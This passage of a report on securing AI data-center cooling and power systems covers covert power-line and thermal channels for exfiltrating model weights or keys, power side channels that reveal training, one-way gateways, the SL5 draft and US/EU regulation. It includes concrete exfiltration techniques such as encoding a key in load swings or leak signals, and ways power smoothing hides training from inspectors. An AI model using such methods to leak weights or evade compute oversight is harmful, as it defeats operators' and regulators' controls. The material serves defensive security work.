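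In *Your Noise, My Signal*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2020) received up to 28 bits per second without touching the cable, using a receiver plugged into an ordinary outlet in another room 27 meters away. This method would probably not work from a neighboring building, because filters typically separate the power networks of different buildings.

Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) describe the test with the setup most like a data center in *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*. They sent at least 1 bit per second from a virtual machine on one server in a rack of several to a receiver at a nearby outlet.

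Cooling systems are even slower, and the published example can only send commands to a computer, not take data out. *HVACKer* (Mirsky, Guri and Elovici, 2017) used an air conditioner to warm and cool a small office. Malware on an isolated PC three meters away read the changes from the PC's own temperature sensor, at 40 bits per hour. An attacker could use this channel to tell malware when to act, but operators control the temperature of a server room so closely that repeated swings should stand out.

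| Signal | Rate | Direction | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHammer, PC's own cable | 1,000 bit/s | Out | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| PowerHammer, server's own cable | 100 bit/s | Out | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Shao and colleagues, outlet in another room | 28 bit/s | Out | 9 seconds | 8,900 years |
| PowerHammer, building's main panel | 10 bit/s | Out | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
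| Wolf and colleagues, server rack | 1 bit/s | Out | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| HVACKer, air conditioner | 40 bits per hour | In | 6.4 hours | Cannot carry data out |

At these rates, nobody could steal a large model, even with 100-fold compression, except perhaps over several years using a sensor on a single computer's cable. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares nine covert channels that use heat, sound, magnetism, radio or power, and none is faster than PowerHammer's 1,000 bits per second. Choi, Jung and Yoon's own channel switches USB power on and off and reaches at most 1 bit per second, so they see it as a threat to short secrets rather than bulk data.

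Short secrets are a realistic target. *BeatCoin* (2018) estimates that PowerHammer could leak the private key of an isolated cryptocurrency wallet in seconds or minutes.

A large computer can also produce an electrical signal that can be measured off site. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) describes a test on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers. The researchers switched several nodes between high and low load once a second and saw the same rhythm in the voltage at their laboratory, about a kilometer away on the same substation. The swing was only 0.2 volts, but they used a small share of the machine. An AI cluster could probably produce a larger swing, though an intruder who controls that many servers likely has faster ways to send data out.

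In principle, malware could send data out through the campus's own power telemetry by raising and lowering the load. If each four-second reading conveyed one bit, a 256-bit key would take about 17 minutes to send. A one-way gateway would not prevent this, because the readings would be genuine and would travel in the permitted direction. Equipment that smooths the load would slow the transfer.

### What power readings reveal about training

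A spy may be able to learn about a data center's computing from ordinary power readings, without using malware. How much the readings reveal depends mainly on where the meter is and how often it takes a reading.

Readings taken next to the chips reveal the most. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU to record 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of data, the software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights.

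Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector fitted only to data from idle time and inference. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, typically within three seconds.

Both studies are meant to help inspectors check future agreements on AI, but a spy could use the same methods with a sensor next to a GPU. Software readings might also be enough. In earlier work cited by Gargiulo and Kulp, readings that GPUs report once a second were enough to detect training reliably when the operator was not trying to hide it.

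A meter at the edge of the campus measures only the total power drawn by all the equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked in that total for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of GPUs calculating and waiting together. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the meter took two or more readings per second. At one reading per second it detected only 33%, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

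Ordinary grid telemetry is too slow to show this rhythm, but fault recorders are fast enough. However, the result comes from a simulation, and other workloads with a regular cycle could look like training.

Power smoothing can hide the rhythm as well. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and 700 watts for 0.3 seconds, an average of 910 watts. To keep the draw on the grid steady, the rack has to absorb the difference during the low phase:

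(910 W − 700 W) × 0.3 s = 63 joules

The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 rack store 65 joules per GPU, so in theory they could flatten this cycle almost completely, though some of it would probably remain in practice. A campus that smooths its load to satisfy the grid operator therefore also reveals less about its training, except to someone who can read a meter between the capacitors and the GPUs.

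Smoothing power draw over seconds does not hide when a run starts, how long it lasts or how much power it uses. A spy could multiply power by time to get the energy used, but this is only a rough guide to the amount of computation because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In tests on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, reported in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operator trying to deceive an inspector could hide extra computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity, and that a power meter alone could not rule out 116%. Most developers are not trying to deceive their utility, so a spy's estimate would probably be more accurate than these figures suggest, but still rough.

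Power use can also reveal something about a model's design. *Energon* (2025) found that GPU power traces during inference varied with a model's size, including its number of layers and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another). Other researchers have recovered weights from physical signals, according to Gargiulo and Kulp. But a grid meter sends too little data to expose a large model's weights. A meter that sends one 16-bit reading every two seconds transmits at most 8 bits per second. Even if every bit described the weights, sending a terabyte would take about 32,000 years.

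## Can facility systems be cut off from the weights?

An AI campus can run with almost no network connection between its facility systems and the computers that hold its model weights. Most signals between them are single numbers or yes-or-no alarms, which can travel over a dedicated wire or a one-way link. The main exception is repair work by outside engineers, who need access only to the facility network. Separation is much easier to design into a new campus than to add to an old one. It does not stop an intruder in the facility systems from switching off the cooling.

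### Virtual networks, firewalls and relay servers

The weakest barrier is a virtual network. A switch, the device that connects computers on a local network, labels each message with a number and delivers it only to ports with the same number, so chillers and servers can share cables without exchanging traffic. This costs almost nothing, but the separation exists only in the switch's settings. One port set to the wrong number joins the two networks, and anyone who steals the switch administrator's password can join them too.

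A firewall checks each connection against rules about which computers may communicate and how. Some firewalls can also read industrial protocols, so they can let a computer read a pump's speed but block an attempt to change it. NIST describes firewalls as typically the main protection for OT. An intruder can get past one by using a connection that the rules allow or by exploiting a flaw in the firewall. The attackers at the Polish wind and solar farms came in through firewalls that also provided remote access.

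Firewalls also need constant upkeep. Each new product requires an exception to the rules, and old exceptions often remain after the equipment they were for is gone. Security Magazine warns that firewalls and virtual networks can be error-prone and take a lot of staff time. But control traffic is more repetitive than office traffic, as NIST points out, so unusual messages are easier to spot. If a building management system (BMS) has sent only the same 25 kinds of number for a year, a login attempt from it should set off an alarm.

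A buffer zone adds relay servers between two firewalls. The facility side delivers its readings to a relay server, and the computer side collects them there, so no connection runs directly between the two networks. An intruder has to do the extra work of taking over the relay server before attacking the other side. But the relay server is allowed to communicate with both networks, which makes it an excellent foothold. NIST therefore advises owners to prioritize patching the computers in this zone. The operator also has more servers to maintain, and data arrives slightly later.

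### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway relies on its hardware, unlike the three barriers above, which depend on software settings that an intruder might change. In the usual optical design, a fiber connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no change to its software can make it send anything back.

Many protocols expect replies, however. A computer that requests a reading over Modbus waits for an answer. Gateways get around this with software on both sides:

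1. On the sending side, the software asks the controllers for their readings and receives the replies in the normal way.
2. It sends copies of the readings through the fiber without waiting for an answer.
3. On the receiving side, other software stores the copies and answers requests for them, much as the original controllers would.

Coleman, an executive at the gateway maker Owl Cyber Defense, explains that data crosses between the networks in only one direction, while each network keeps its normal two-way communication. Owl Cyber Defense's *Nuclear Power Facility Meets US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cybersecurity Regulations* describes a plant that uses a gateway to copy Modbus readings and a database of past measurements to its business network.

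Nuclear plants are the best precedent for this kind of separation. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, described an acceptable design with five levels of protection in a draft of its main cybersecurity guide. Safety and security systems are in Level 4, the most protected, and data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers to enforce this direction with hardware that has a transmitter on the more protected side and a receiver on the other. It issued the final guide in February 2023, as its *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced. According to *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, critical systems at US plants have either an air gap or hardware-based isolation.

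A campus can't simply copy the direction of the nuclear gateways, though. Those gateways let data out because nuclear operators mainly fear a harmful command coming in, whereas AI developers mainly fear the weights getting out. A gateway that sends data only from the AI computers to the facility network stops an intruder in a chiller controller from sending commands to the servers, but the weights could leave through it. If the gateway sends data only from the facility network to the computers, a malicious message might still reach a server, but nothing can come back over that link.

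To protect the weights, the gateway should therefore let data flow only toward the computers. Defense and intelligence agencies have long used gateways this way to bring data into secret networks without letting secrets out. The campus must also not add a second gateway in the opposite direction between the same two networks, because the pair would amount to a two-way connection.

The nuclear precedent may not last. NRC slides on future plants warn that remote access and autonomous operation could jeopardize security based on a protected perimeter. Remote maintenance and AI-run cooling pose the same risk to AI campuses.

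### Hardwired signals and air gaps

A hardwired signal carries even less information than a one-way gateway. A pair of wires and an electrical contact can signal only "leak" or "stop". The NRC gives analog links at strategic points as an example of digital isolation. EPRI recommends analog interfaces or other one-way methods for passing data from the systems that operate a plant to the systems that monitor and diagnose it.

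An intruder who controls the sending equipment can still send a false signal, and someone inside the building can cut the wire. Engineers usually wire a safety contact so that a broken wire counts as an alarm, and a loose connector can therefore also shut down a rack. Each new signal needs its own wiring, and a "leak" contact cannot show how bad the leak is.

An air gap, with no connection at all, is the strongest barrier. People then have to carry data across on a drive or type it in, which briefly bridges the gap each time. The NRC counts carrying files by hand as an indirect connection, and it expects plants to protect standalone systems as diligently as connected ones. An air gap can also disappear unnoticed, for example when a technician installs a replacement part that contains a radio.

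### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's Level 5 goal into specific requirements for AI data centers. They published draft 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose participants include security staff from AI developers and data center companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

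The draft divides a site into Red and Black Zones. Any system with network access to protected information, such as the weights of the most capable models, must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, although it can be in the same building.

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps where pipes, ducts and cables for cooling, power and fire suppression pass through. The zone also needs radio shielding, and wireless devices are forbidden. Dedicated power conditioning is meant to stop anyone from learning about the computing through the power lines. It should also weaken covert signals sent through the building's wiring, but it cannot hide the campus's total power use.

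The protected network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, the computers that can read the most important weights are in separate Weight Enclaves, each at a single site. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The draft leaves the size of the limit open. If a developer wanted the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, the limit would be:

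8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 250,000 bits per second

If a thief could compress the weights by a factor of 100, the limit would have to be about 2,500 bits per second, slower than many old telephone modems. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

#### What does the draft require of building controls?

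The draft has no rules specific to building controls. Its communications controls cover enclave edges, encryption and links between sites, but they do not mention a BMS, a chiller or an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Appendix A lists the isolation of power, cooling and fire suppression shared between Red Zones as an open question. That question covers, for example, one chiller plant serving two protected halls, but not whether the plant may exchange data with the servers.

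The zone definitions still imply that a BMS that exchanges data with the cluster manager cannot be in a Black Zone, because it has a network path toward the weights. Moving it into the Red Zone, on the protected network, would mean cutting its links to the utility and the equipment makers. To keep those links, an operator must leave the BMS in a Black Zone and remove its network connection to the AI computers. On this reading, the draft rules out the live two-way link in NVIDIA's designs.

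It is less clear whether a one-way gateway into the Red Zone would be acceptable. The draft requires all external data to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening. The rule is mainly about training data and other inputs that could corrupt a model, but its wording would also cover temperature readings and leak alarms, and a leak alarm can't wait long. A hardwired contact would probably avoid the problem, although Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss such signals.

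These gaps apparently remain. Judging by an unofficial web copy, the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the text on June 4 but kept the version number 0.1, and the *Open Questions* page still lists shared power, cooling and fire suppression. Thiergart was due to present the standard at a July workshop on AI data center security, according to NIST's agenda (2026).

### A design for one campus

Suppose a developer is planning a one-gigawatt campus with 4,000 racks of 250 kilowatts each, divided into eight cooling zones of 500 racks. The campus has two networks with separate cables and switches. The computer network is inside the Red Zone and includes the servers, storage, cluster manager, scheduler and the racks' power shelves. The facility network is outside the Red Zone and includes the BMS, chillers, coolant distribution units, UPS units, generators and meters.

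The coolant distribution units are in a gallery next to the data hall, and each rack's breaker and meter are in an electrical room, so contractors can service them without entering the Red Zone. The leak-sensing ropes and valves inside the hall contain no computers. Plain wires connect them to controllers outside.

| Flow | Direction | Barrier | If the signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak under a rack | Facility to computers | Facility controls stop the leak alone; one-way gateway reports it | The scheduler sees that the servers are down |
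| Leak inside a tray | Computers to facility | Hardwired contact for each rack | A broken wire counts as a leak |
| Rack power data | Stays on the facility side | No connection; facility meters measure it | Cooling returns to a safe fixed setting |
| Cooling demand | Stays on the facility side | No connection; controller uses the same meters | Water runs colder than necessary |
| Power and cooling limits | Facility to computers | One-way gateway | Servers return to a preset limit |
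| Grid measurements | Facility to utility | Utility's own meter; one-way gateway for UPS and generator status | Staff report by telephone |
| Curtailment order | Utility to computers | A person retypes it; 4–20 milliamp signal if orders are frequent | Batteries or generators carry the load |
| Maker's monitoring | Facility to maker | One-way gateway | Site staff check the equipment |
| Maker's repairs | Both ways, between maker and facility | Relay server that site staff switch on | An engineer visits |
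| Logins, backups and remote-access hosts | None | No connection; each network has its own | Each side recovers separately |

When a tray leaks, the computers have to signal the breaker and the valves. This is the only signal in the design that leaves the computer network. The rack's power and cooling then stay off until a person resets them, so an intruder on the servers could use each contact only once before someone came to look. In principle, the intruder could still encode a message in the choice of racks. Choosing 31 racks out of 4,000 gives enough combinations to represent any 256-bit encryption key, but staff would very likely notice 31 simultaneous leak signals.

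The contacts are also expensive to install. If each rack needs one circuit for the leak rope, one for the valves and one for the contact, 12,000 circuits have to cross the wall of the Red Zone, each with a filter to keep radio signals in. Grouping the racks in rows of 16 would reduce the number to 750, but then one leak would shut down 4 megawatts of computing.

**Rack power and cooling demand.** The facility's meters can measure each rack's power at the breakers without any message from the computers. If the computers reported it instead, one 16-bit reading from each of 4,000 racks every ten seconds would add up to 6,400 bits per second, well over the strict limit of 2,500. The meters also don't show which job is using the power, information that would interest a spy but that the cooling system doesn't need.

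AI-run cooling can use readings from power meters at the breakers instead of a network link to the servers. A meter read every second or two gives the cooling controller almost the same information about a rack's heat as the servers would. A pilot with GB200 racks responded within ten seconds, and the meters should be fast enough for that. The controller would lose advance notice of large jobs, but the scheduler can make up for this by starting them gradually, which also helps the grid.

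The computers must receive current limits on power and cooling, such as how much cooling remains after a chiller fails. The gateway should pass only numbers in a fixed format. Software on the computer side should reject any value outside a set range and build a new message from the number, rather than forward the original. A developer who followed the strict reading of the SL5 draft would also remove this gateway and use a few hardwired contacts with meanings such as "reduce to half power." The developer would then lose the dashboards that combine facility and server data, and some of the savings from sharing spare power.

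Curtailment orders need dedicated equipment only if they are frequent. That equipment is a small receiver that has no connection to the facility network and turns each order into a current on a wire. Cuts needed within seconds still depend on a relay and batteries at the campus.

### Which flows need two directions?

Very few of these flows need a two-way link. Handling a leak may require a signal in each direction, but each signal can have its own wire. A curtailment order needs confirmation, which the utility's meter provides. Today's designs for AI-run cooling use a two-way link, but local meters and a controller on the facility network can replace that link.

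Equipment makers can also monitor their equipment over a one-way link. Owl Cyber Defense's *Implementing DHS Best Practices to Secure Industrial Control Systems* quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's advice to use one-way hardware wherever one-way communication is enough, including for "monitoring only" access.

Repairs are different because an engineer who changes a setting has to see what happens. Local staff could make the changes while the maker advises by telephone, but this is slow and requires well-trained technicians around the clock. For repairs that need a specialist, the best arrangement is probably a temporary connection through a relay server in a buffer zone. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in six other countries, covers such links. Rockwell Automation, which makes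 industrial controllers, gives an example based on that guidance in which a connection through a secure gateway replaces a vendor's permanent VPN. Cisco recommends giving each maker access only to the equipment it services, and only for a limited time.

Under this design, an intruder who took over the chiller maker's monitoring center could not get in through the monitoring link and would have to wait for a repair. If site staff open only one cooling zone at a time, the intruder could then reach the chillers for 500 racks, or 125 megawatts of computing. A badly written firewall rule might also let the intruder reach the BMS and send false limits through the gateway to the computers, which could slow the servers.

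Attackers would still have no network route to take the weights out, although malware already on the servers could leak a short key through the campus's power use.

### Acknowledgments and updates

A common objection to one-way gateways is that the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived. If the receiver crashes, readings are lost until someone notices. Numbering the messages reveals gaps, and sending each one several times protects against random errors. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being lost, all three copies of a message will be lost about once in a million messages. Repetition does not help when the receiver is switched off, so the receiving side also needs an alarm for when readings stop arriving.

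For measurements, this is a minor problem because a new reading arrives within seconds. It would be serious for an emergency stop, so the design uses wires to signal leaks inside the racks.

Updates are a bigger problem, because equipment that can only send data out cannot download a patch. The NRC accepts updates that staff bring in by hand if the plant checks them for known malware and verifies that nobody has altered them on the way. These checks can miss new malware, and they further slow patching, which is already slow at most sites. But patching a flaw that attackers can exploit only over the network is much less urgent when the network has no way in.

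### Laptops and removable media

Contractors' equipment raises a stronger objection because it can defeat even an air gap. NEI's guidance for the US nuclear industry lists five ways to attack a critical device: physical access, the supply chain, portable media, wired connections and wireless connections. A one-way gateway protects against only wired attacks, so the NRC warns that a gateway alone is not adequate protection. The NRC's rules also cover the laptops technicians use to program controllers.

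Nuclear plants check removable media at scanning stations before anyone plugs them into critical equipment. NEI (2018) warns that a compromised station could give attackers a way in, since files for many devices pass through it. In many cases, plants had not classified these stations as critical equipment.

An AI campus should own the laptops that connect to its controllers, keep them on site, and allow contractors to bring in files but not computers. The facility and computer networks need separate laptops, drives and scanning stations, because a shared drive could carry malware one way and stolen keys the other.

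The SL5 draft also requires that a vendor in a Red Zone be escorted at all times by someone with the highest internal clearance, and that the site log everything the vendor does. Ten contractors working in different places would need at least ten of the developer's most trusted people to watch them. This is a strong practical reason to put pumps, breakers and meters outside the Red Zone.

### Shared logins

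Separate cabling gives little protection if the same password works on both networks. NIST notes that several people at an OT site may log in with one shared account. If an administrator uses the same password for the BMS and the cluster manager, an intruder who steals it from the BMS only needs a way to reach the cluster manager's login page. A login service shared by both networks has the same weakness.

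Two login services with separate accounts and passwords solve most of the problem, and they are cheap compared with shielded walls. They add administrative work, because someone has to close two accounts when an employee leaves, and a forgotten one may stay open for years. For the most sensitive operations on weights, the SL5 draft also requires two people to approve each action, so a single stolen login is not enough.

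### Adding barriers to an existing campus

Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot add the measures in their draft on short notice. This is certainly true of continuous walls and radio shielding, because installing them would probably require emptying the data hall. NIST similarly says that replacing all old OT equipment is sometimes neither affordable nor technically possible in the short or medium term.

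Network barriers are easier to add, but the owner first has to find every connection. The NRC's method is to start at each critical device and trace every cable to its end, including links to power, ventilation and fire suppression. This would take months at a campus with tens of thousands of devices, though it may reveal modems and cables that nobody documented.

An existing campus should start by separating the shared logins, backups and remote-access hosts. These connections matter most because they can let an intruder run commands or take whole files, and staff can separate them without rewiring any racks. The campus can then replace the link between the BMS and the cluster manager with a one-way gateway, which affects only a few places. Staff can install hardwired leak contacts last, during planned maintenance, because a crew fitting ten racks a day would need 400 working days to cover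 the whole campus. Where an old controller cannot accept patches, NIST suggests placing a small protective device in line with it.

This would close most of the routes between facility equipment and the weights at a small fraction of the cost of a new building, but the campus would still not meet the SL5 draft.

### Shutdowns

Separation's most serious limit is that it protects only the weights, not the cooling and power. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of models and research among their security goals, but their draft has no control that would keep the cooling running.

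Nuclear practice is stricter here. The NRC puts support systems in Level 4, alongside the safety systems, if an attack on them could harm safety. A campus that followed this example would protect its cooling and power controls from the outside world almost as carefully as its weights. It would probably have to give up most remote repairs, which is a serious drawback if a specialist needs a day to arrive.

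A cheaper approach is to limit how much an intruder can turn off at once. Cisco recommends separate network zones for each cooling loop or data hall, so that an attack stays within one zone. Mechanical safeguards also help, such as a valve that cannot close completely or a thermostat that starts a backup pump without software. Staff should also be able to run the pumps by hand.

The operator can also cut its outside links during an attack. The joint guidance calls for a plan to do this, and Rockwell Automation's summary adds that owners should test the plan and make sure it does not compromise safety. Testing matters because some equipment shuts down when it loses its network connection. NIST advises owners to decide in advance to what extent their equipment can keep operating without communications. A coolant distribution unit should keep pumping at its last safe setting when it loses contact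 with the BMS. Otherwise, disconnecting the network could cause the same outage as the attack.

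## Which rules and standards cover these systems?

As of early December 2026, no US rule appears to require AI data centers in general to protect their cooling and power controls from intruders. Binding cybersecurity rules cover the grid companies that supply these data centers. NERC's proposed rules for data centers are meant to keep the grid stable. Guidance for building controls and AI computers is voluntary, and NIST's new draft on AI data centers leaves out power and cooling. EU rules go further, but mainly for companies that sell data center services to others.

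### NERC's plan to register data centers

Federal regulations require users, owners and operators of the bulk power system (the high-voltage grid and the power plants that supply it) to register with NERC (Texas RE, 2026). In practice, NERC's own criteria determine which kinds of company must register. In spring 2026, NERC (2026) confirmed that these criteria did not yet cover data centers.

Registration makes NERC's standards binding on a company. NERC and FERC can both enforce them, and Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warned developers of a substantial risk of FERC enforcement.

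NERC's first draft, published on April 1, 2026, proposed one new category, the Computational Load Entity. *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (Climate Solutions Law, 2026) lists its thresholds as 20 megawatts of load, a 60-kilovolt connection and more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. On August 19, NERC replaced this draft with one that has higher thresholds and separate categories for a Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) compares both drafts with the Texas rules.

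| | NERC, April draft | NERC, August draft | Texas, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 20 MW | 50 MW | 75 MW |
| Connection voltage | 60 kV | 100 kV | No minimum |
| Type of site | Any with at least 1 MW of computing load | Mainly computing | Any large load |

NERC expects US data centers to have 79,502 megawatts of load by the end of 2027. The August thresholds would cover 86% of that load, compared with 80% if NERC raised the load threshold to 75 megawatts. A gigawatt campus would be far above either threshold. Its owner could not avoid registration by splitting it into smaller buildings or connecting it to the grid at several points, because NERC counts everything at one location together.

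Separate owner and operator categories make sense for leased campuses, where one company may own the site and another may run it. But NERC defines an operator only as the company that "operates" the site, which leaves it unclear whether a tenant counts as an operator if it runs the servers while the landlord runs the chillers and UPS units.

#### Status in December 2026

The plan is not yet in force. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on July 16, gave NERC until December 31 to submit the first standards and the registration criteria. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) notes that the order itself set no requirements for data centers.

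The August thresholds did not change in the final ballot, and FERC has had the standards since November. Brinckman expected FERC to approve the package in the first quarter of 2027. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), US registration under the new criteria can begin only after FERC's approval.

#### What the first standards cover

NERC (2026) lists three new standards. CLO-001 covers connection studies and modeling data, CLO-002 covers operational data and communications, and CLO-003 covers protection settings and disturbance recording.

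CLO-002 matters most for network links. Brinckman shows that it borrows from existing standards that let grid operators specify the data they need and issue instructions that companies must follow, so it will probably make some of the recommendations in NERC's May alert legally binding. Campuses might then add links to grid operators before any binding rule covers how they secure their end of those links.

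NERC has until March 1, 2027 to send FERC a plan for further standards. Brinckman lists data centers' behavior during grid disturbances as the next main subject and does not mention cybersecurity. NERC has also published a guideline for data center companies and equipment makers, but NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes it as non-binding.

### Would the grid's cybersecurity standards apply?

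NERC's binding cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, would probably apply to the utility's equipment but not to the data center's. Each NERC standard lists the categories of company it covers, so NERC would have to add the two new categories to the CIP standards, which it does not seem to be doing. None of the three new standards is a CIP standard, nor are any of the existing standards that Brinckman lists as their models. FERC's July order does not mention cybersecurity.

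This is an inference, since neither NERC nor FERC appears to have addressed the question directly. FERC could change the answer, because it can order NERC to write or revise a standard, as it did in July.

The limits of the CIP standards are easiest to see by following an order to reduce load from the grid operator to a campus.

1. The grid operator's control center sends the order to the utility's control center. CIP-012 protects this link. FERC (2020) approved the first version, and ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) gives July 1, 2026, as the date a new version took effect.
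2. The utility sends the order to a terminal in its substation. Other CIP standards can cover the utility's control center and this terminal, with stricter requirements for equipment that is more important to the grid.
3. The terminal passes the order to a gateway on the campus. CIP-012 probably does not cover this link, because a campus operations room controls a customer's equipment rather than the grid. Any security requirements would have to come from the connection agreement.
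4. The gateway passes the order to the facility network or the job scheduler. No grid cybersecurity rule covers this step.

A campus with its own large power plant may be an exception. If the plant supplies enough power to the grid, its owner may have to register as a generator owner. The CIP standards could then apply to the plant's controls, but not to the chillers or the AI servers.

There is a good case for extending the CIP standards to the largest campuses. The grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of data center load by accident in July 2026, and an intruder who controlled the UPS units at four one-gigawatt campuses could cause a similar loss on purpose. The main arguments against extending them are that compliance takes a lot of staff time and paperwork, and that the losses so far have come from equipment settings rather than attacks. NERC is probably right to deal with the settings first,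 but that doesn't justify leaving cybersecurity out of the later standards.

Even if NERC extended the CIP standards, they would do little to protect model weights. They are meant to keep the grid working, so a campus could probably comply while its BMS still had a two-way link to the cluster manager.

### Guidance for building controls

On August 19, 2026, after several weeks of attacks on infrastructure, NIST published a short infographic of security steps for owners of building control systems. The announcement, *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer, 2026), describes the infographic as a quick start for owners with limited resources. It lists water, transportation, energy, manufacturing, healthcare, and food and agriculture as sectors that could benefit, but does not mention data centers.

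NIST's longer guide to OT security, SP 800-82, is more useful for the developer of a gigawatt campus, who can afford much more than a quick start. NIST is revising the guide and said in August that it expected to publish a draft later in 2026. In a separate multi-year project, NIST (2026) plans to identify the security measures that different types of building need at different levels of protection. That approach could suit data centers well, because a chiller failure that would make an office uncomfortable can stop an AI cluster within minutes.

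All of this is voluntary for private companies. It mainly protects the building's operation, though some measures, such as separating networks, also help protect model weights.

#### IEC 62443

ISA/IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It also covers building management systems, according to an interview in BetaNews' *Why building management system cybersecurity is critical [Q&A]*.

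An owner who follows the ISA/IEC 62443 series of standards groups equipment with similar security needs into zones. Each link between zones is a "conduit" with its own rules. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against accidents and casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). At an AI campus, for example, the chillers that serve one data hall could form a zone, and the manufacturer's monitoring link could be a conduit into it. Other parts of the series set requirements for equipment makers and service contractors.

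The IEC 62443 security levels are easy to confuse with RAND's numbered security levels, which are about protecting model weights. A chiller plant that meets IEC 62443 Level 4 should be very hard to sabotage, but someone might still be able to copy the weights from a server next door.

IEC 62443 is binding only where a law or contract requires it. Contracts are probably the most practical way to apply it to AI campuses, because a developer ordering 1,000 UPS network cards has enough buying power to refuse cards with built-in passwords. The developer would have much less influence over cards already installed in a building it rents.

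### The EU's NIS2 Directive

Of these instruments, only NIS2, adopted in 2022, imposes a broad cybersecurity duty on data center operators. It takes effect through each member state's national law and generally covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including providers of data center and cloud services.

These companies must manage the risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The definition of a data center service includes the facilities for power distribution and environmental control, so the law also covers an operator's chillers and UPS units.

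The directive's introductory text excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models only on its own campus may therefore not count as a data center provider, although it could still fall under the rules for another service it sells, such as cloud computing.

NIS2 is mainly about keeping essential services running. It also covers the confidentiality of data, which would include stored model weights, but it does not mention weights or require protection strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

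### Standards for the AI computers

NIST's most relevant document is the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). NIST published it on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. It is a joint project with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main center for testing AI models. It follows the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

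The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the systems that store data, run AI work and give people access to it. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that this guidance misses. They explicitly exclude the OT that manages power and cooling, along with the building, the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff. They assign these to a "correlative initiative", but their introduction gives no name or start date for it. NIST's building security project could supply some of the missing guidance, but NIST has apparently not linked the two.

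Dividing the work this way is reasonable because few people are experts in both GPU clusters and chillers, but it leaves no one clearly responsible for the connections between the two sides. For example, the cluster manager is part of the computing environment and the BMS is not, so a team working only from SP 800-239 could secure one end of the link between them and never examine the other. Power shelves are even harder to classify because they are power equipment on the servers' management network.

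#### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* in February 2026. The paper examined widely used standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit standard. It assumed a data center with one owner and one user, built to train frontier models.

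FAI concluded that these standards work well for ordinary data centers but were not written with AI training in mind. For example, they do not treat checkpoints as critical data. Developers and operators must therefore either protect an AI cluster like any other data center or invent their own rules. An outside auditor would have no agreed way to judge such rules.

Only one of the six main gaps covers facility systems, and it groups them with physical security. FAI argues that attacks through OT matter more when the attacker is a capable state. It also found that data center standards rarely call for enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites. This finding fits the research on covert channels through building wiring.

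For the short term, FAI recommends starting with the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security measures, and adapting it to AI clusters. It also wants operators to isolate the networks that manage servers and give them the highest level of protection. This would help against an intruder who reached a power shelf on such a network. But none of the near-term recommendations in FAI's summary deals specifically with cooling or power controls, so an operator could follow them all without changing the BMS.

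Of the documents aimed at AI data centers, the SL5 draft has the strictest rules for protecting the weights, but it too is voluntary.

### Coverage by instrument

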